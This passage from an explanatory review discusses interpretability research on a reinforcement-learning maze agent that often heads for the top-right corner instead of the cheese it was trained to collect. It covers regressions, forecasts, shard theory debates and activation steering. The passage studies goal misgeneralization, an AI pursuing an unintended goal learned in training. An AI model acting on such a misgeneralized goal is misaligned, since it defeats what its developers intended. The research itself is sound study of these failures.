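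MacDiarmid, posting as monte m, answered with heatmaps from 10,000 mazes with decision squares, showing how often the mouse found the cheese at each horizontal and vertical offset from the corner. The mouse always found the cheese when it was in the 5×5 patch used during training, and its success rate declined nonlinearly farther away. MacDiarmid noted that this was not direct evidence of causation. Large offsets occur only in large mazes, so the decline could partly reflect maze size, which was not among the eleven features in the regressions.

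A pair of mazes in the March post makes a causal effect more plausible. The mouse goes four squares out of its way to pick up cheese near the corner in one maze, but won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner in the other. But Mini and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how general the pattern is.

### The same regression on other networks

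Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression on the *n* = 5 agent and twelve other networks, covering *n*×*n* training regions for *n* from 3 to 15. They used about 550 mazes for each network. They left out *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 because those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

Corner distance had a negative coefficient in all thirteen regressions, from −1.212 to −2.286, and so did path distance, from −0.276 to −1.606. The coefficient for Euclidean distance was negative in nine, exactly zero in three and positive in one. The team used L1 regularization, which penalizes large coefficients and can set a coefficient to exactly zero when its feature contributes too little. From *n* = 9 to *n* = 14, the Euclidean coefficient stayed within 0.15 of zero.

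The results for the *n* = 5 agent show that the split between the two distances to the cheese means little in samples of this size. In its roughly 550 mazes, the coefficients were −0.348 for path distance and −0.745 for Euclidean distance, compared with −0.577 and −0.516 in the main analysis. Both pairs add up to −1.093, so the combined effect of distance to the cheese barely changed, even though path distance looked more important in the main analysis and Euclidean distance looked more important for the *n* = 5 agent.

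### Scoring the distance forecasts

In the appendix to his questionnaire, TurnTrout asked, for each of ten distances, whether a shorter distance would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese, "controlling for the other factors on the list". One respondent, who expected the mouse to mill around near the corner, published a full set of credences. The table compares the six credences that concern the cheese with the results of the single-feature regressions and the six-feature regression.

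| Shorter distance makes cheese more likely? | Credence | Feature alone | With the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, Euclidean | 70% | Yes | Yes, but weak |
| Decision square to cheese, path | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| Cheese to top-right square, Euclidean | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Cheese to top-right square, path | 92% | Yes | No |
| Cheese to training region, Euclidean | 80% | Yes | No |
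| Cheese to training region, path | 82% | Yes | No effect |

The Brier score for such forecasts is the average squared difference between each credence and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. This respondent scores 0.04 against the single-feature results. Against the six-feature regression, counting "no effect" as a no, the score is 0.39, worse than answering 50% every time. The respondent correctly predicted which distances correlate with reaching the cheese, but not which effects would remain after controlling for the other features.

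The second score is harsh, because the question was partly unanswerable. The list included three path distances, one of which is exactly the sum of the other two, so nobody can vary one while holding the other two fixed. The Euclidean distances from the cheese to the corner and from the cheese to the training region are so similar that their separate coefficients also mean little.

The respondent gave credences of 32% to 40% for the four distances from the decision square to the corner or the training region. These credences lean toward "no", which was right for the Euclidean distance to the training region, the feature with the puzzling positive sign. The team published no coefficients from a model with several features for the other three distances.

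The respondent also gave a 40% chance that path distance predicts success only because of stray steps, but the edited mazes are evidence against this. Another respondent, who had talked with the team about its results, expected straight-line distance to the cheese to matter and path distance not to. The evidence turned out to be much stronger for path distance.

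## Do the results support shard theory?

Grietzer and Turner thought shard theory explained their regressions better than a fixed utility function did. They began with the simplest utility-function account. The cheese always has the value V(cheese), the corner always has the value V(corner), and every step of delay multiplies a value by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. At a decision square *s* steps from the cheese and *t* steps from the corner, the agent takes the cheese when

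V(cheese) · γ^*s* > V(corner) · γ^*t*

The values and γ are the same in every maze, so only the path distances *s* and *t* can affect the choice. If a straight-line distance changes the choice while *s* and *t* stay the same, this account is wrong.

In the 9×9 maze described earlier, the decision square (1, 3) is 14 steps from the corner and 8 steps from the cheese at (3, 5). If the cheese is worth 10, the corner 15, and γ is 0.9, the discounted values are 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30 for the cheese and 15 × 0.9¹⁴ = 3.43 for the corner, so the agent takes the cheese. Now suppose the side passage instead runs right to (3, 3), down to (3, 1), right to (5, 1) and up to cheese at (5, 3). The cheese is still 8 steps from the decision square, and its straight-line distance from the corner is still 7.2, but its straight-line distance from the decision square has grown from 2.8 to 4. Both discounted values are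 unchanged, so the agent should still take the cheese. Turner expected the real agent to go for the cheese less often in such a case, because its rewards in training came from nearby cheese.

With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, path distance would barely matter either. Even if the corner were 100 steps farther away than the cheese, discounting would lower the corner's value relative to the cheese's by only about 10%. The account can explain the clear effect of path distance on the real agent only if the two values are nearly equal or the discount is much steeper than in training.

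### Which distance counts against the simple account

The team's argument emphasizes the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese, the feature with the weakest support. Corner distance is also a straight-line distance, and the evidence for it is much stronger. One of the April regressions comes close to the right test because it includes the steps from the decision square to the cheese and from the cheese to the corner, which together determine both *s* and *t*. Corner distance still had a coefficient of −2.181, so the argument against fixed values doesn't need the weaker Euclidean effect. However, in this kind of regression, a nonlinear effect of path distance or an effect of maze size could appear as an effect of corner distance.

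The simple account predicts one result better than the team's own reasoning did. The mouse went for the cheese more often when the corner was far away, which had puzzled the team. The formula predicts this because a larger *t* makes the corner less attractive.

Grietzer and Turner also proposed a rival to their own explanation. In it, the agent receives some value every turn, and more the closer it is to the top-right corner. Reaching the cheese adds a fixed bonus. The agent discounts the future and plans as if the episode continued after it reached the cheese, so it counts the walk back. An eight-step side passage therefore uses sixteen turns that it could have spent nearer the corner. The closer the cheese is to the corner, the more value the agent still receives during those turns, and the less it loses by taking the detour. One fixed utility function would thus produce both of the well-supported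 effects, path distance and corner distance.

They doubted that a model like this would pass a numerical test but thought it deserved a fair chance. Neither the April post nor the October paper reports such a test. The rival model has no obvious explanation for an effect of Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese, so that effect counts more against it than against the simplest account.

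### Do the agent's priorities change as it moves?

Grietzer and Turner weakly suspected that the agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its priorities in a given maze change with its position. This would be harder to reconcile with any fixed utility function. But data from decision squares can't show whether they were right, because they record the agent's preference at only one place in each maze. An agent that gives the cheese a strange but fixed value, based on the maze's layout, could make the same choice there as an agent whose attraction to the cheese changes as it moves.

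A test would need several positions in the same maze. A mouse that has gone *k* steps into the side passage is *s* − *k* steps from the cheese and *t* + *k* steps from the corner. After four steps in the example, the discounting formula gives the cheese a value of 6.56 and the corner 2.25. An agent that preferred the cheese at the decision square should prefer it more with each further step, so it would be inconsistent if it turned back more often than its random moves would explain. Grietzer and Turner noted that the team's plots of the agent's preferred direction at every square contain this kind of information, but they published no systematic check.

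They also argued that even if some utility function fits the agent, it may need such an odd mixture of distances that a description in terms of shards is shorter and more natural. They thought it was clear that no reasonable utility function describes the agent perfectly, so for them the question was which approximation works best. They didn't write out the two descriptions and compare their length or accuracy.

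In the October paper, Mini and colleagues give a shorter argument that the agent has context-dependent goals. They reason that if features of the maze predict where the agent goes, then context, rather than chance, determines its goal. This rules out random choice but not a utility function, because the agent in the discounting formula is also predictable from the maze, and its values never change.

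### Forecasts made without shard theory

Turner's best claim to a successful prediction is that shard theory led him to propose the Euclidean test before the project began. But a prediction supports a theory only to the extent that other views make the result less likely. In the forecasts he collected, one respondent expected Euclidean distance to the cheese to matter because of the network's architecture. The respondent reasoned, without mentioning shard theory, that convolutional layers treat every part of the image alike, so a rule like "go to the cheese when it is nearby" should be easy to learn. However, this respondent had talked with the team and warned that the answers might be spoiled.

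Another respondent, without explaining why, gave a 70% chance of a Euclidean effect after controlling for the other distances. Suppose shard theory made the effect 90% likely and a person without the theory would have said 70%. Even if the effect is real, it would then multiply the odds in favor of the theory by only 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3.

A reader of the March post by Mini and colleagues couldn't see what the work had to do with shard theory. Turner pointed to the post's claims about context-dependent goals and added that each goal consists of smaller circuits that researchers can manipulate separately. He thought the team had looked for shards and found them. He also said he had not yet carefully worked out how much credit the theory deserved, which would depend on the predictions and reasoning he had recorded in advance. Most of those records appear to be unpublished.

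One critic later argued that shard theory is a new name, rather than a hypothesis, for the common assumption that neural networks are collections of heuristics. Turner replied that he had always taken that assumption to mean many shallow statistical rules. He sees shard theory as describing how interlocking heuristics gradually build up into intelligence, and the order in which they form. The regressions can't support this part of the theory, since they describe only the finished agent.

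Opinion on shard theory has remained divided. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion about models that write out their reasoning, one participant thought the theory described the decisions of current language models fairly well, but called it dangerously incomplete as a model of humans and of future general AI built on language models.

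### Does training select for reward?

In the comments on the March post, Turner drew the stronger conclusion that the result refutes "extremely confident versions" of the view that reinforcement learning selects very strongly for goals that maximize reward during training. In a common description of reinforcement learning, training selects the policies that earn the most reward, and the network's built-in tendencies only break ties. Going to the corner was not enough for this agent to earn full reward in training, so Turner argued that, if this description were right, training should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese.

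A reader asked, "Does anyone do this?" The reader pointed out that if built-in tendencies only broke ties, training would nearly always produce a network that simply memorized its training data, and hardly anyone predicts that.

Turner's argument also has a gap. The agent reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, so its policy as a whole earned close to the maximum reward. A policy of heading for the top right and then going to any cheese nearby does almost as well in training as pure cheese-seeking, and the network's tendencies could have determined which of the two it learned. The result is evidence against the view that training produces a single simple goal that maximizes reward, but it is much weaker evidence against the view that training selects policies that earn a lot of reward.

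### Belief or motive

The team edited channel 55 to steer the mouse and described the channel as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. Another reader of the March post thought the channel more likely encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief but need not change the agent's desire for cheese. Editing the belief could also steer the mouse, just as a person who comes to believe a restaurant is somewhere else would take a different street without any change in appetite.

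Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant all the computation in the network that draws the agent toward a target, where the cheese's location determines the target if the maze has cheese. This definition includes a signal for the cheese's location. He added that any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that don't look like motivation on their own. The reader accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in how training builds motivations than in controlling agents this way.

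Grietzer's answer depended more on evidence. Several channels encode the cheese's location, and he thought each started a slightly different computation that makes the agent more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The team had some evidence for this. Editing channel 42 affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze, unlike editing channel 55, and Mini had found signs that later layers use the two channels very differently. If Grietzer is right, the network doesn't have a single belief about the cheese that feeds a single desire. But in March the team said it did not yet understand how later layers use any of these channels.

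The October results fit the reader's interpretation well. The edited agent sometimes ignores the location the researchers chose, just as the ordinary agent sometimes ignores real cheese. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually still headed for the top right. One would expect this if the edits change where the agent perceives cheese but not its willingness to pursue it.

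Another experiment gives better evidence of separate influences. The team altered a maze so that its top-right reachable square was higher up, then subtracted the network's activations in the original maze from its activations in the altered one. Adding this "top-right vector" made the agent more likely to choose the path to the corner, but subtracting it did not make that choice less likely. In one maze, adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, so the two influences are at least partly separable. However, researchers could also separately adjust the terms of a utility function that had one term for cheese and another for the corner.

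### A weak agent or an easy task

A commenter on the April post thought the agent was too weak to show how smarter agents make decisions. The commenter predicted that as agents improve, "it seeks cheese" will become a simpler and more accurate description than one in terms of shards. Turner disagreed and offered to bet. He thought shards described even GPT-4 and humans better.

He gave several reasons for thinking the agent was strong enough. It learned to get the cheese in nearly every training episode. Langosco and colleagues had trained a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer, and it also learned the task, so the agent had more capacity than it needed. Mini had retrained networks with the same architecture and seen similar behavior. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese.

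The commenter proposed training an agent with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes to see whether it would also pass up the cheese. The commenter was willing to bet at even odds that it would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a result above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. Their forecasts differ enough that the experiment would be informative, but no result appears to have been published. Turner also thought the outcome would matter little for shard theory as applied to language models, which don't depend on such elaborate algorithms.

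Another commenter suspected the simplicity of the training task rather than the size of the network. The first commenter then predicted that a slight change in training would produce a pure cheese-seeker, for example if the cheese could also appear in the bottom-right corner or in 25 fixed squares scattered across the maze. Turner expected that many slight changes would not do this, but he thought the scattered squares had a good chance of producing something closer to an agent that seeks cheese everywhere. For training with two corners, he leaned toward predicting an agent that goes far to the right when it misses the cheese and ends up either high or low in the maze.

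A pure cheese-seeker could fit shard theory, since different rewards should produce different shards. The two-corner experiment is therefore more useful than the one with scattered squares, because Turner's forecast for it is about how the agent would fail. Neither Turner nor the commenters reported running either experiment.

The first commenter had also asked whether a larger network could learn an explicit path-finding algorithm. Turner thought this was basically ruled out without a considerable change in architecture, because search is awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, later found planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers had given it no explicit model of the game. The researchers used linear probes to read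 from its activations which squares it planned to step onto and which way it planned to push the boxes. The agent built these plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changing the plans changed its behavior.

The Sokoban agent also uses convolutions, but unlike the maze agent it has memory and processes each position in three rounds before it moves, so the finding is compatible with Turner's answer. The finding also does not settle the dispute about goals. Turner had said that agents made of shards can act on predicted consequences, which he distinguished from searching for the best way to achieve one fixed objective. Bush and colleagues showed how their agent plans but did not test whether its objective stays the same across situations.

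### Later studies of the maze networks

In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a participant in the ARENA training program looked for parts of the same agent that push it toward the wrong goal. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer was usually highly active when the route to the cheese led up. This activity was a less reliable signal in large mazes with cheese outside the training region, but when it was strong, the mouse still went up 95% of the time and usually missed the cheese. Changing the channel's values in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the success rate from 40% to 52%.

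The researcher suggested that many such components each push the mouse toward a certain move, and that the last layers add up the pushes. A commenter said this was basically shard theory, and the researcher, who hadn't thought of the theory while writing, agreed. This is mild support for the theory, because the researcher wasn't looking for shards. But channel 121 pushes the mouse up whether the cheese or the corner lies that way, and the study doesn't show how such preferences for a direction combine into a cheese shard or a corner shard.

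Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used one of the networks from Langosco and colleagues to test another possibility, that the corner is a stopping point on the way to the cheese and the agent would turn to the cheese after reaching it. They put the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese in the bottom left. The mouse had less than a 10% chance of taking the move toward the cheese. In a maze without cheese, it preferred a move left that brought it closer to the corner over a move up, with 96% probability, so it wasn't simply drawn upward. Each of these results comes from a single maze.

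Also in 2024, a participant in a BlueDot Impact course on AI safety examined how far the cheese's influence reaches. In a maze with no walls and no cheese, the agent headed for the top right mainly when it was near other edges or corners, and showed no clear preference in the middle. Adding cheese strongly changed the agent's moves near the cheese but barely changed them far away. Yet probes on most layers could detect almost perfectly whether cheese was present, wherever the agent was. The agent's network seems to represent distant cheese without the agent acting on it, which fits the idea that the cheese's influence depends on context.

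However, a steeply discounted cheese goal would also fade with distance, and the effects of path distance and straight-line distance can't be separated in this experiment. Without walls, the path distance is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, so it usually rises and falls with the straight-line distance.
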